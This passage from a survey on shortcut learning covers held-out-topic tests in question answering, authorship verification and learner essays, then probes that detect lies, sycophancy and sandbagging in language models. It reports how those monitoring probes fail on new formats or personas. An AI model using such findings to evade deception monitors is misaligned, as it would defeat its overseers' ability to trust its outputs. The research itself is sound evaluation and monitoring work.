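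Much recent work on arguments prompts large language models instead of fine-tuning small ones. In *ArgBench* (2026), GPT-4.1 did best and the largest open models came close. Models of 32 billion parameters or more generally did best overall when the prompt included a few labelled examples. A prompted model isn't trained on thousands of labelled sentences about seven topics, so it can't learn a shortcut from them, but it may still associate controversial subjects with arguments. This work often reuses the older datasets, and *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026), which covers models up to GPT-5.2, also examines their shortcomings.

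### Shortcuts that datasets share

In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) measured shortcuts in question-answering models directly and compared the results with out-of-distribution tests. They took ten models trained on SQuAD, a popular dataset in which models pick out the words in a passage that answer a question, and ranked them in two ways.

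One ranking was based on the models' scores on another dataset, and the other on how much they relied on five known shortcuts, such as choosing whatever is closest to words from the question or answering any "who" question with the first person in the passage. To measure reliance, the researchers divided SQuAD's test questions into those a shortcut could solve and those it couldn't, then calculated how much accuracy dropped from the first group to the second.

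If out-of-distribution tests expose shortcuts, the models with the highest scores should be the ones that rely on shortcuts least. Štefánik and colleagues measured the agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs,

which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Ten models make 45 pairs, so a τ of 0.70 means that about 38 pairs are in the same order, and a τ of 0.09 means that about 25 are.

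They also trained a new model on each dataset and measured its reliance on the same shortcuts:

| Dataset | As a test: agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) | As training data: accuracy lost without the shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

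Scores on two of the five other datasets were much less informative about shortcuts than scores on the ordinary SQuAD test. Someone who picked the model with the highest score on NaturalQuestions or NewsQA could end up with one that relies on shortcuts 23% more than the model that relies on them least.

A held-out test can miss a shortcut that also works in the test data, because a model can use it to score well there. Topic words, for example, carried over from one controversy to the next. The last column shows that models trained on the other datasets also picked up SQuAD's shortcuts, some of them about five times as strongly.

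Shared shortcuts can't be the whole explanation, however, because TriviaQA is one of the two worst datasets for training but the best for testing. Štefánik and colleagues suggest that the format of the passages also matters. SearchQA passages contain markers between sections, and NaturalQuestions passages contain references, so the scores may depend mainly on how well a model handles the format.

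The SQuAD test may also look better than it is. The researchers measured reliance on SQuAD's own test questions, so the two rankings share data and are likely to agree for that reason alone. Better models also tend to score higher on any test and rely less on shortcuts, which would produce agreement even if the test didn't expose shortcuts. With only ten models, the differences among values from 0.70 to 0.81 are too small to interpret, but the two lowest values are far below 0.70.

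Tests designed to expose shortcuts have a similar weakness. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the remedy that works best on one such test can do poorly on another. They advise developers to choose the test that most resembles their own problem.

### Topic leakage

A held-out topic can also overlap with a training topic. In the fan-fiction data that Brad and colleagues used for authorship verification, *X-Men: Evolution* and *X-Men: The Movie* are separate fandoms, so a split by fandom can put one in training and the other in the test set, even though they share characters, places and plots. In *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification*, Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong (2024) use the term "topic leakage" for overlap in content between training and test topics that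 have different labels.

Leakage is a matter of degree, since any two topics share some content. In the argument data, Waldis and colleagues found that 86% of the words in a part-of-speech test had already appeared in training when the topics were the same, and 81% when they were different. Most of those words are presumably common ones that don't indicate the topic, but the figures show how much of a text stays familiar when its topic changes.

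Sawatphol and colleagues propose a method called Heterogeneity-Informed Topic Sampling, or HITS, which selects a set of topics that differ from one another as much as possible. It needs a dataset that already has topic labels, and it works as follows:

1. Turn every text into an embedding, then average the embeddings of each topic's texts to get one embedding for the topic.
2. Start with the topic that is, on average, least similar to all the others.
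3. For each remaining topic, calculate its similarity to every topic selected so far, and from these a leakage score.
4. Add the topic with the lowest leakage score.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are *m* topics, and discard the rest.

The similarity is cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. If *S* is the set of a topic's similarities to the topics already selected, its leakage score is

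*l* = mean(*S*) × max(*S*).

HITS includes the maximum similarity in its leakage score to catch near-duplicates. Suppose three topics are already in the set. Candidate A has similarities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 to them, and candidate B has a similarity of 0.6 to each. A rule based on the mean alone would choose A, because its mean is 0.5 and B's is 0.6, although A is almost a copy of one selected topic. Multiplying the mean by the maximum gives leakage scores of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for A and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for B, so HITS chooses B.

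They used HITS to select 70 of the roughly 4,000 fandoms in the fan-fiction data, and drew five random sets of 70 for comparison. They divided each set into ten folds by topic, so every test used seven fandoms absent from training. In the random sets, the most similar training and test topics included the two X-Men fandoms (similarity 0.97) and *Star Wars* with *Star Wars: The Clone Wars* (0.96). The closest pair in the HITS set was *Girl Meets World* and *One Tree Hill* (0.87). The average similarity between training and test topics differed less, at 0.84 in the random sets and 0.78 in the HITS set.

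The researchers also built a method that was supposed to fail when the topic changed. It hides the most frequent words, so that "The dogs and cats are running in the garden" is reduced to "dogs", "cats", "running" and "garden", and compares what is left of the two texts. They tested it alongside four ordinary methods. The scores below average AUC and three other measures:

| Method | Random topics | HITS topics | Fall |
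|---|---|---|---|
| Character sequences | 0.927 | 0.926 | 0.001 |
| PPM (text compression) | 0.926 | 0.913 | 0.013 |
| LUAR (fine-tuned language model) | 0.889 | 0.887 | 0.002 |
| Topic words only | 0.874 | 0.852 | 0.022 |
| O2D2 | 0.671 | 0.648 | 0.023 |

The topic-only method's score drops by 0.022, which is statistically significant but very small. It still scores 0.852 on topics chosen to have as little in common as possible. O2D2's score drops slightly more, but its scores varied so widely between tests that the drop could be due to chance.

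The topic-only method hardly suffers, perhaps because it takes only a vocabulary and two cut-offs from the training data. For each new pair of texts, it checks whether they use the same content words and, if they do, leans towards "same author". If two stories by one author tend to share subject matter, this shortcut works in any fandom, including fandoms unlike those in training. Making the test topics more distant doesn't remove the cue, because it lies in the relation between the two test texts. HITS is a remedy for leakage, but this shortcut seems mostly to carry over to new topics rather than depend on leakage.

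### More stable rankings and the RAVEN benchmark

Sawatphol and colleagues also argue that leakage makes rankings unreliable, because a method that uses topic gets an advantage in only some folds. They ranked the five methods in each fold, and the rank correlation across all pairs of folds averaged 0.86 for the random sets and 0.92 for the HITS set.

This improvement is also modest. With five methods, swapping two neighbours in a ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.90, so a rise of 0.06 is slightly more than half the effect of one swap. O2D2 came last in every fold and the topic-only method was nearly always fourth, so most of the changes in ranking were among the top three. The random sets ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and they could be compared with only one 70-topic HITS set because HITS always selects the same topics.

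The result also depends on the settings. The correlation for HITS was between 0.88 and 0.93 with 50 to 90 topics, but it fell to 0.84 with 100, below the average for random sets of 70. The choice of embedding mattered even more, and the correlation was only 0.65 with embeddings from latent Dirichlet allocation. Sawatphol and colleagues chose their embedding because it gave the most stable rankings, which makes the 0.92 somewhat optimistic. Stable rankings also don't guarantee that a test is free of shortcuts, because rankings would be stable if a topic cue helped the same methods in every fold.

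The HITS set and the random sets form a benchmark called RAVEN. Developers train and test a method on both, and the difference between its two average scores indicates how much it relies on topic. Sawatphol and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical method whose average score drops from 0.80 to 0.56. The drops they measured were at most 0.023, and by this criterion O2D2 would depend on topic slightly more than a method that uses only topic words. The two parts also have different test texts, so a difference in scores may reflect differences in difficulty, as with any seen-unseen gap.

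HITS needs many topics to choose from, so it would be of little use for the argument data, where discarding similar topics might leave only four or five of the eight. Merging similar topics keeps all the data and prevents the same leakage, since both X-Men fandoms would then be on one side of the split. Sawatphol and colleagues also tried this, and the rank correlation was 0.89 instead of 0.92. For a small dataset, keeping all the data is probably worth the lower correlation.

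Sources differ in more than topic. *GerAV* (2026) describes large language models fine-tuned to verify authorship in German. Models did better on messages from the platform they had trained on. For Gemma, the advantage was 0.11 in F1 on Twitter and 0.06 on Reddit. The paper attributes this to characteristics such as style, topic or length, but the cross-platform scores don't show which was responsible. *AuthBench* (2026), a test of 47 neural models, covers several genres and text lengths, which makes those two easier to examine separately.

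### Reversing the link

When researchers suspect that a classifier uses topic as a shortcut, they can run a stronger test than a hold-out by reversing the link between topic and label, as Altakrori, Cheung and Fung (2021) did in *The Topic Confusion Task*. Their task was authorship attribution, which means deciding which of several known authors wrote a text. They used 508 articles from *The Guardian* by 13 journalists, nearly all of whom had written roughly ten articles on each of four topics: politics, society, the UK and the world.

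Each run used 12 authors, divided into two groups of six. The training set might contain only the first group's articles on politics and the second group's articles on society. The test set would then swap the topics, with the first group's articles on society and the second group's on politics. The other two topics were used to tune the classifiers.

The classifier's errors then fall into two kinds. In a same-group error, it picks a wrong author from the right group. In a cross-group error, it picks an author from the other group, whose training articles were on the test article's topic. A classifier that relies on topic will make mainly cross-group errors. If topic played no part, errors would be spread evenly over the 11 wrong authors, and about 55% would be cross-group because six of those authors are in the other group.

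These are some of the results, in percent, next to the accuracy on an ordinary test with held-out topics:

| Method | Correct, held-out topics | Correct, reversed topics | Same-group errors | Cross-group errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical sequences | 71.0 | 72.0 | 11.5 | 16.6 |
| Word sequences | 77.7 | 62.5 | 7.9 | 29.6 |
| BERT | 71.1 | 52.1 | 8.4 | 39.6 |
| RoBERTa | 75.8 | 58.9 | 6.8 | 34.3 |
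| Common words, style and grammar | 82.8 | 83.3 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Random guessing | 7.7 | 8.3 | 41.7 | 50.0 |

The classifier based on grammatical sequences uses only the order of word types, such as an adjective followed by a noun. It does as well as BERT on held-out topics, so that test gives no reason to prefer either. When the link is reversed, BERT classifies barely half the articles correctly, and more than 80% of its errors are cross-group. The share for the grammatical classifier is 59%, close to the 55% expected if topic had no influence. A classifier based on word sequences does better than the grammatical one on held-out topics but worse when the link is reversed. The method in the fifth row, which hides rare words and adds measures of style and grammar, does no worse after the reversal.

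Holding out a topic can't show whether a classifier would rely on topic rather than style. In the usual design, every author has written on the training topics, so topic doesn't help identify the author and there is no shortcut to learn. The test then measures only how well the classifier does without the shortcut. When a training set does link topic to author, an article on a new topic doesn't favor any particular wrong author, so the classifier can fall back on whatever else it has learned. In the reversed test, the article's topic is linked to the wrong author, so a classifier that gives topic more weight than style will get the article wrong.

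The low scores for BERT and RoBERTa date from 2021 and are based on very little data. Altakrori and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each author's articles, then attributed each test article to the author whose copy predicted it best. With about ten articles per author, all on one topic, each copy must have learned a good deal about politics or society. A large language model that compares two texts directly might behave quite differently.

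Reversed tests are also harsher than real life. A journalist who has written only about politics may well write about society one day, but two groups of journalists are unlikely to swap subjects completely. The 52.1% is therefore evidence that BERT relies heavily on topic when the training data makes it useful, but it is a poor forecast of BERT's accuracy on next month's articles. Some researchers consider the harshness necessary. *Spawrious*, an image benchmark from 2023, includes reversed links because its makers found that some existing benchmarks vary the strength of a spurious link but never reverse it.

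The same design would work for idioms. A developer could train a classifier on literal sentences about music and idiomatic ones about business, then test it on idiomatic sentences about music and literal ones about business. A classifier that used only topic would get every sentence wrong. Each expression would have to appear with both labels in both topics, or the classifier could succeed or fail by memorising expressions. Few expressions in the existing idiom data have enough sentences for that, so someone would probably have to write new sentences.

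## Held-out topics in tests of truth and deception probes

A language model writes false sentences as fluently as true ones, so its output alone doesn't show whether it is misstating something it could have got right. Researchers hope to detect this from its embeddings, so they train a probe on the embeddings of true and false statements, or of honest and deceptive replies, and use it to flag suspect output. The probe adds little compute, because the model computes the embeddings anyway. If the probe is linear, researchers often call the direction that separates true from false a truth direction.

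Unprompted lies are hard to collect in large numbers, so researchers usually create training data by instructing the model to be dishonest or giving it a deceptive role to play. The instruction then correlates with the deception label, and the probe may learn to detect the instruction instead of deception. A topic or sentence template that correlates with the label can cause the same problem.

### A simpler case: language proficiency

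The same problem arises with essays by language learners, where what a model believes is not at issue. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to predict a learner's level from an essay. They used 6,049 essays from nine collections in seven languages, with five levels from A1 (beginner) to C (advanced). Exam questions differ by level, so a probe could predict the level from the topic. For example, beginners might describe a holiday while advanced learners debate a policy.

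They tested five kinds of probe on seven embedding models, first on held-out essays from the same collections and then on a collection left out of training. For comparison, they trained a classifier that saw only the length of the essay and the average lengths of its sentences and words. The measure was quadratic weighted kappa,

κ = 1 − Σ (*i* − *j*)² *O*ᵢⱼ / Σ (*i* − *j*)² *E*ᵢⱼ,

where *O*ᵢⱼ is the number of essays at level *i* that the probe puts at level *j*, and *E*ᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance gives 0, and an error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one.

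| | Same collections | New collection |
|---|---|---|
| Probes, average | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Lengths only | 0.446 | 0.336 |

The probes' lead over the simple classifier shrinks from 0.141 to 0.043. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes learned properties of particular collections, such as topic and language, rather than a general sign of proficiency.

Topic probably explains only part of the drop. The lengths-only classifier has no direct information about topic, and it still loses 0.110, about half as much as the probes. The collections also differ in language, grading and the mix of levels. For example, only two of the 806 Italian essays are above B1, and only one of the 488 essays in an English collection is below it.

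Recognising the collection would help little by itself. The published counts imply that guessing each collection's most common level would be right 37.6% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always guessing B1. A strong shortcut would have to work within collections, as the exam questions could. Holding out questions within one collection would test for such a shortcut more directly than holding out the whole collection.

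### Topics that don't predict the label

Truth datasets usually pair each true statement with a false one, so about half the statements on every topic are true and knowing the topic doesn't help a probe tell them apart. Holding out topics then lowers the probe's performance only slightly, as Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) found with medical exam questions in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*.

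They took 500 questions, each with its right answer and one wrong answer, and had a language model rewrite them in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's words, clinical notes and casual online English. They then trained probes on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to tell right answers from wrong ones. To test new topics, they trained on seven medical specialties and tested on eight others. To test new styles, they trained on textbook prose and tested on the other three. They also tried two other exam datasets, MMLU and MedMCQA:

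| What changed | Average fall in AUC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Dataset (MMLU) | 0.12 |
| Dataset (MedMCQA) | 0.21 |

A new dataset can change the topics, the style, the difficulty and the way wrong answers are invented, all at once. Mishra and colleagues argue that this is why researchers disagree about whether truth probes generalise. Rewriting MedMCQA questions in the training format did not explain the 0.21. The comparison between new styles and new datasets is slightly unfair, because Mishra and colleagues chose the best layer for each style using its test scores but kept the layer fixed for new datasets.

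Truth probes can work across much bigger changes of topic. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) built datasets for five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethics. They trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B. Each probe had an AUC above 0.95 on its own kind of truth and transferred well to the other four. The probe trained on definitions had an AUC of 0.99 on facts about the world.

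Four of the five datasets also share a format, in which the user asks for a fact and the model replies with a true or false statement. The ethics data instead describes an action and then says "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong", so the good transfer doesn't depend entirely on the shared format.

### What a score below chance implies

The same probes failed on two other kinds of lie. To collect sycophantic lies, Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions with no other context, then asked them again with a user who claimed expertise and stated an answer. They counted the reply as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer for the user's. In the matching honest example, the user stated the answer that the model already favoured. The model therefore agreed with the user in both examples, so a probe couldn't separate them by detecting agreement.

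The other set, expectation-inverted lies, consists of ordinary true and false statements that follow a request to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user expects falsehoods, so Ying and colleagues label the true statements as lies.

Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUC of about 0.55 on both sets, barely above chance. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted lies and tested on ordinary truth scored much lower, about 0.28.

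The probe's AUC of 0.28 shows that its scores are informative but reversed, since flipping them would raise the AUC to 0.72. This may be because false statements counted as honest in its training data, and the probe partly carried that rule over to data where true statements counted as honest. If it had learned only factual truth with the sign reversed, its AUC would have been close to 0.

By the same reasoning, a probe that detected only factual truth should score close to 0 on the expectation-inverted lies. The factual probes scored about 0.55, so the request to pretend must change the embeddings enough that the ordinary truth direction no longer separates the statements well.

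Negation can also produce scores below chance. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) summarises earlier work by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, who found that probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones because truth occupies two dimensions of the embeddings rather than one. In simplified form, suppose that a true statement shifts the embedding by **a** and a false one by −**a**. There is also a shift **b**, which points one way for true affirmative statements and the other way for true negated ones:

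| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | **a** + **b** | −**a** − **b** |
| Negated | **a** − **b** | −**a** + **b** |

A simple probe trained on affirmative statements scores texts along **a** + **b**, so a true negated statement scores |**a**|² − |**b**|², as in the feature-strength experiments. If **b** is longer than **a**, the probe scores false negated statements above true ones. If the training data has equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, **b** cancels out of the averages and the probe learns **a**, which works for both kinds of statement. The general direction **a** is present in either case, but training only on affirmative statements doesn't separate it from **b**.

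### New topics in an old format

A probe can score perfectly on new topics and still rely on a shortcut in the format. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained probes to tell honest answers from lies in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 12 facts each from geography, science and history. Training on one topic and testing on another gave an AUC of 1.000 in all six combinations.

However, every lie followed a prompt that began by proposing a fiction game, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. Nyoma points out that the probe may have learned to recognise this difference. Holding out topics can't test for that because the type of prompt predicts the label in every topic. Similarly, a shortcut shared by two datasets still works when a probe trained on one is tested on the other.

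Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes judging a probe's score against two others. The floor is the best score possible from some simple part of the input, and the ceiling is the best possible from all of it. The probe's share of the range between them is

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For the six tests in *Rift*, a program that only checked whether the prompt contained the fiction game would label every example correctly. The floor and the ceiling would both be 1, so a probe's score could not show that it detects anything else.

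Nyoma then changed the format by adding a bluffing game, in which the model has to make the user believe something false. This experiment used a different kind of probe, which described each embedding by its similarity to the embeddings of 48 neutral prompts so that models with different architectures could be compared. Probes trained on one game and tested on the other had an average AUC of 0.873 within a model family and 0.821 across families. The probes therefore detect something the two games share, but it may still be the instruction to deceive.

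Prompt length is another possible cue, since the prompts for lies were longer. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler to equalise the lengths, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 stayed at 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. The filler also disturbed Phi-3's embeddings unusually strongly, so it isn't clear whether length had been the cue.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026) directly compare similar and dissimilar formats in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. They trained five deception probes on Llama 3.1 8B with pairs of examples in which the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation, called the assistant either honest or deceptive. In both examples, the assistant said the same beginning of a true fact. On held-out facts, three of the five probes had an AUC of 1.000.

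They then tested the probes on two new test sets. In the first, as in training, the honest and deceptive examples had identical answers and differed only in the system prompt, and four of the five probes scored above 0.95. In the second, the scenario and question stayed the same and only the answer differed, and the best probe scored 0.706.

Both members of each training pair contained the same answer, so a probe could learn only how the system prompt affected that answer's embeddings, not what a deceptive answer looks like. Model size may also matter, since Bajwa and Poesio note that an earlier probe on a 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.964 on the harder set.

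They also trained sycophancy probes on claims about cities, translations, companies and other facts, and tested them on arithmetic. The best score was 0.879, compared with 0.976 on the training topics. The template was again the same: a professor states a belief, and the assistant replies in one line. A probe could do well here by detecting whether the reply repeats the professor's answer. In the training data, 29% of the non-sycophantic replies also agree with the professor, because the professor is right. If the arithmetic data has the same share, a probe that detected only agreement would have an AUC of

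0.71 × 1 + 0.29 × 0.5 = 0.855,

since it would rank sycophantic replies above every disagreement and tie with every honest agreement. The 0.879 is hardly higher. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not check for this shortcut, which comparing sycophantic with honest agreements would expose.

### Flat-earthers and forced errors

In September 2026, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who deny facts. They gave three models 15 such personas, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of Orwell's Oceania, with about 100 questions for each. For every question, they collected a true answer from the model as an ordinary assistant and a false one from the model in persona, for a total of 8,916 responses.

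In this form, the system prompt reveals the label, because true answers always follow the assistant's prompt and false ones always follow a persona's. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the persona's prompt. The flat-earther says the Earth is round in one example and flat in another, so a probe has to judge the answers themselves.

They built three further tests in which a suspected cue pointed to the wrong answer, much as Altakrori and colleagues swapped topics between authors. The compliance test asked the model to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, then paired a correct answer in the wrong format, "(13)", with a wrong answer that follows the formatting rule, "[11]". Of the other two tests, one made the false answer more probable than the true one, and the other gave the persona a false belief without telling it to state that belief.

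These are the AUCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. The probes differ mainly in their training data:

| Training data | Different prompts | Shared persona prompt | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
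| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The two probes that fall below chance under the shared prompt were trained on data with prompts telling the model to be honest or dishonest. The two most stable earlier probes were trained on examples that differed in what the assistant said. This fits the results of Bajwa and Poesio, whose probes, trained on examples with different prompts, performed poorly when only the answers differed.

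All five earlier probes in the table score well below 0.5 on compliance, so they tend to rank the obedient wrong answer as more honest. But compliance can't fully explain the failures with personas. A true answer also disobeys the flat-earther's prompt, yet the probe with the lowest compliance score (0.032) has the highest score of the earlier probes under the shared prompt (0.901). The embeddings may represent obeying a formatting rule differently from staying in character.

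von Klinski and colleagues trained their new probe on simple statements about cities, Spanish translations and chemical elements. They included negated statements and questions to which the system prompt demanded the wrong answer. In that last group, the true answer was both disobedient and improbable, so neither obedience nor probability could predict truth across the training data.

The perfect compliance score was therefore expected, as they say. The 0.976 score is better evidence because the training data contained no personas and none of the persona questions. On a newer model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on all three tests of suspected cues. However, it scored only 0.171 with the shared persona prompt, so at least one misleading cue must remain unidentified.

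### Unfamiliar wording

A probe can also fail because the model's own embeddings stop separating true statements from false ones. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this by training and testing over 2,000 probes on altered statements. Each probe's training and test statements had the same kind of alteration, so a low score could not come from a mismatch between them.

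They added typos and stray punctuation, negated statements, translated them into French and Spanish, and rearranged them in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*. They measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity,

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(wordᵢ | earlier words)),

where *N* is the number of words, or parts of words, in the statement. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

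On simple statements in their original wording, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of at least 0.96. Scores fell as perplexity rose across four datasets and ten models. Larger models were not clearly better. With a non-linear probe, scores for Llama 3.1 70B fell the fastest, though large models did slightly better with a method based on the model's own answers. Scores fell less on some topics, such as sociology, than on others, such as world history, and familiarity with the topic didn't explain the difference.

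Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is tied to familiar wording. Part of the decline could have another cause. Enough typos can make a name unreadable, and then no embedding could show whether the statement is true. In Garg's terms, the ceiling, or best possible score, would have fallen. Garg measured such a fall in small networks trained to combine the results of imaginary studies. After a change in the data, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe's share of the available range rose slightly, from 78% to 82%. This objection applies less to the Yoda sentences, which keep all their words.

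Negation barely affected the scores of probes trained on negated statements. The embeddings therefore still contained the information, and the earlier failures on negated statements came from what the earlier probes had learned.

### Is there a general truth direction?

Poor transfer between datasets has two plausible explanations. A model may represent factual error, flattery and role-play separately, with no direction common to all of them, or it may have a common direction that probes miss because their training data is too narrow. A failed transfer can't show which explanation is correct, because many directions separate one dataset perfectly and a probe finds only one of them.

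Ying and colleagues looked for a common direction by training one probe on all their kinds of truth and lying together. It did about as well on each kind as the best probe trained on a single kind, even on the sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. This shows that one direction can separate all these examples. Because the training data included every kind of lie tested, the result doesn't show whether the probe would work on a new kind. Ying and colleagues also note that the direction could be a sum of several narrow ones.

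In a further experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, they removed the directions that worked for all kinds of truth, then found others that worked for one kind and almost no other. They then shifted the model's internal values along each direction as it compared right answers with wrong ones. Most of the narrow directions slightly increased its preference for right answers, while the general one reduced it. They conclude that general directions exist alongside narrow ones, but may be more useful for monitoring a model than for changing what it says.

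Some researchers had argued against a general direction because probes trained on different tasks pointed in nearly unrelated directions. That argument is weak, since most dimensions of an embedding hardly vary and so hardly affect a probe's scores. Ying and colleagues weight the comparison by how much the test data varies. For probe directions **u** and **v**, the similarity is

**u**ᵀΣ**v** / √(**u**ᵀΣ**u** × **v**ᵀΣ**v**),

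where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test embeddings. This measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The close fit is less surprising than it looks, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe already works there, another whose scores follow it closely has to work too.

Stronger evidence that narrow training is at fault comes from Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained a probe on role-play scenarios with Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on three other sets. Two were about insider trading, and the third was about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. They then limited the probe to a few principal components, the directions in which the training embeddings vary most. In every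 case, the probe's weights came only from the role-play data:

| Components available to the probe | Insider trading, report | Insider trading, confirm | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| All information | 0.706 | 0.874 | 0.606 |
| Chosen using labelled test-domain examples | 0.929 | – | 0.832 |
| Chosen by description | 0.881 | – | 0.662 |

The middle row is an upper bound, because the researchers used labelled examples from each test domain to find the components that worked best. Between 7 and 15 components were enough. The role-play data therefore contained directions that worked for other lies, but the ordinary probe gave most weight to other directions.

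For the last row, a language model read the role-play examples at the extremes of each component, described what distinguished them, and judged whether the difference would apply elsewhere. This method required no examples from the test domains. It closed 78% of the gap to the upper bound on the insider trading reports but only 25% on sandbagging. Transfer to the remaining insider trading set was already too good for that set to be informative. Yoo and Skapars used one model and one training set, so the method may not work as well elsewhere.

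The strong result of von Klinski and colleagues on unfamiliar personas also suggests that probes trained on better data can find a more general direction. But variety alone isn't enough, since the proficiency probes were trained on eight collections of essays and still did badly on the ninth. Adding negated statements or forced wrong answers helps because it breaks a specific link between a cue and the label, whereas adding another topic in the same format leaves that link intact.

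A fairer test would train on several formats, hold out each in turn, and report the lowest score. Consistently high scores would be evidence for a general direction. Low scores would not settle whether one exists, because the training formats might still share a misleading cue. Either way, a probe with low scores would miss new kinds of lie if it were used to monitor a model. Post-training, which turns a raw model into a chat assistant, can make this worse. The AUC of factual probes on sycophantic lies fell from 0.74 before post-training to 0.59 after it in the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and from 0.74 to 0.62 in the one with 70 billion.

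The studies also differ on what a general probe should detect. Ying and colleagues call a true statement a lie if the model was asked to pretend to be dishonest, because the statement violates the user's expectations. Von Klinski and colleagues would call the same statement honest, because they judge it against what the ordinary assistant would say. A probe that perfectly followed one definition would therefore misclassify such statements under the other.

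## What "unseen" means for a model pretrained on web text

The held-out tests in the earlier sections control which labelled examples a classifier or probe trains on, but almost none of them control the text the language model itself learned from during pretraining. "Unseen" can therefore mean that an expression is absent from the fine-tuning or probe-training data, from the examples in the prompt, or from the pretraining text.

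"Kick the bucket" can be unseen in the first two senses but not in the third. Suppose a developer removes every sentence with this idiom from a classifier's training set, then tests the classifier on two example sentences from Sharara and Abi Akl, "He finally kicked the bucket after a long illness" and "She kicked the bucket across the yard". The idiom is unseen in the first sense. If someone gives the same sentences to a large language model without any examples, the idiom is unseen in the second sense too. But both models' pretraining data almost certainly contained the phrase many times. Sharara and Abi Akl took their idioms partly from Wiktionary and film subtitles, the kind of text that web corpora contain. Papers about idioms also use "kick the bucket" as a stock example and usually explain its meaning.

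The term "zero-shot" obscures these differences. In *AStitchInLanguageModels* (2021), an idiom dataset, and in the SemEval competition, it refers to the fine-tuning data. For prompted models, it usually refers to the prompt. Neither usage indicates whether the model saw the test material during pretraining.

The gap between a fine-tuned model's scores on seen and unseen expressions is still informative. If researchers hold out expressions at random, these should be about as common in the pretraining text as the others, so the gap reflects the labelled data. The score on unseen expressions is harder to interpret, because pretraining could have supplied ordinary uses of an expression, its dictionary definition, or the test sentences with their labels. The score may therefore not carry over to a newly coined idiom. Human readers also rely on ordinary uses and definitions, but a model that has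 memorised the labelled test sentences doesn't need to interpret them.

### Test rows in the training corpus

In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Gorla and Puduppully (2026) found labelled test data in the training corpus of Tabula-8B, a version of Llama 3 8B trained further on about 4 million tables from the web and GitHub. The model reads a table row as text and predicts a missing entry. Its developers had reported gains of 5 to 15 percentage points over standard methods for tables. They acknowledged that up to a third of the test tables might also be in the training corpus, but argued that this made little difference.

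One test dataset has 753 rows about women's participation in the labour force. Gorla and Puduppully searched the corpus for its unusual column names and found all 753 rows, with the answers, though some columns had slightly different names, such as "k618" for "kids618". Tabula-8B was right 99.6% of the time on this dataset, where always giving the more common answer would score about 57%. This score is therefore not evidence that the model can generalise to new rows.

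Another dataset asks what day of the week a workout took place, given its date and other details. The search found none of the workout records, but it found 844 records in unrelated tables that contained both "2021-11-30" and "Tuesday". Gorla and Puduppully call this task leakage, since the model could recall the day instead of calculating it. Whether recall counts as cheating depends on what the test is for. Knowing a date's weekday is like knowing what "kick the bucket" means, which nobody expects a reader to work out each time.

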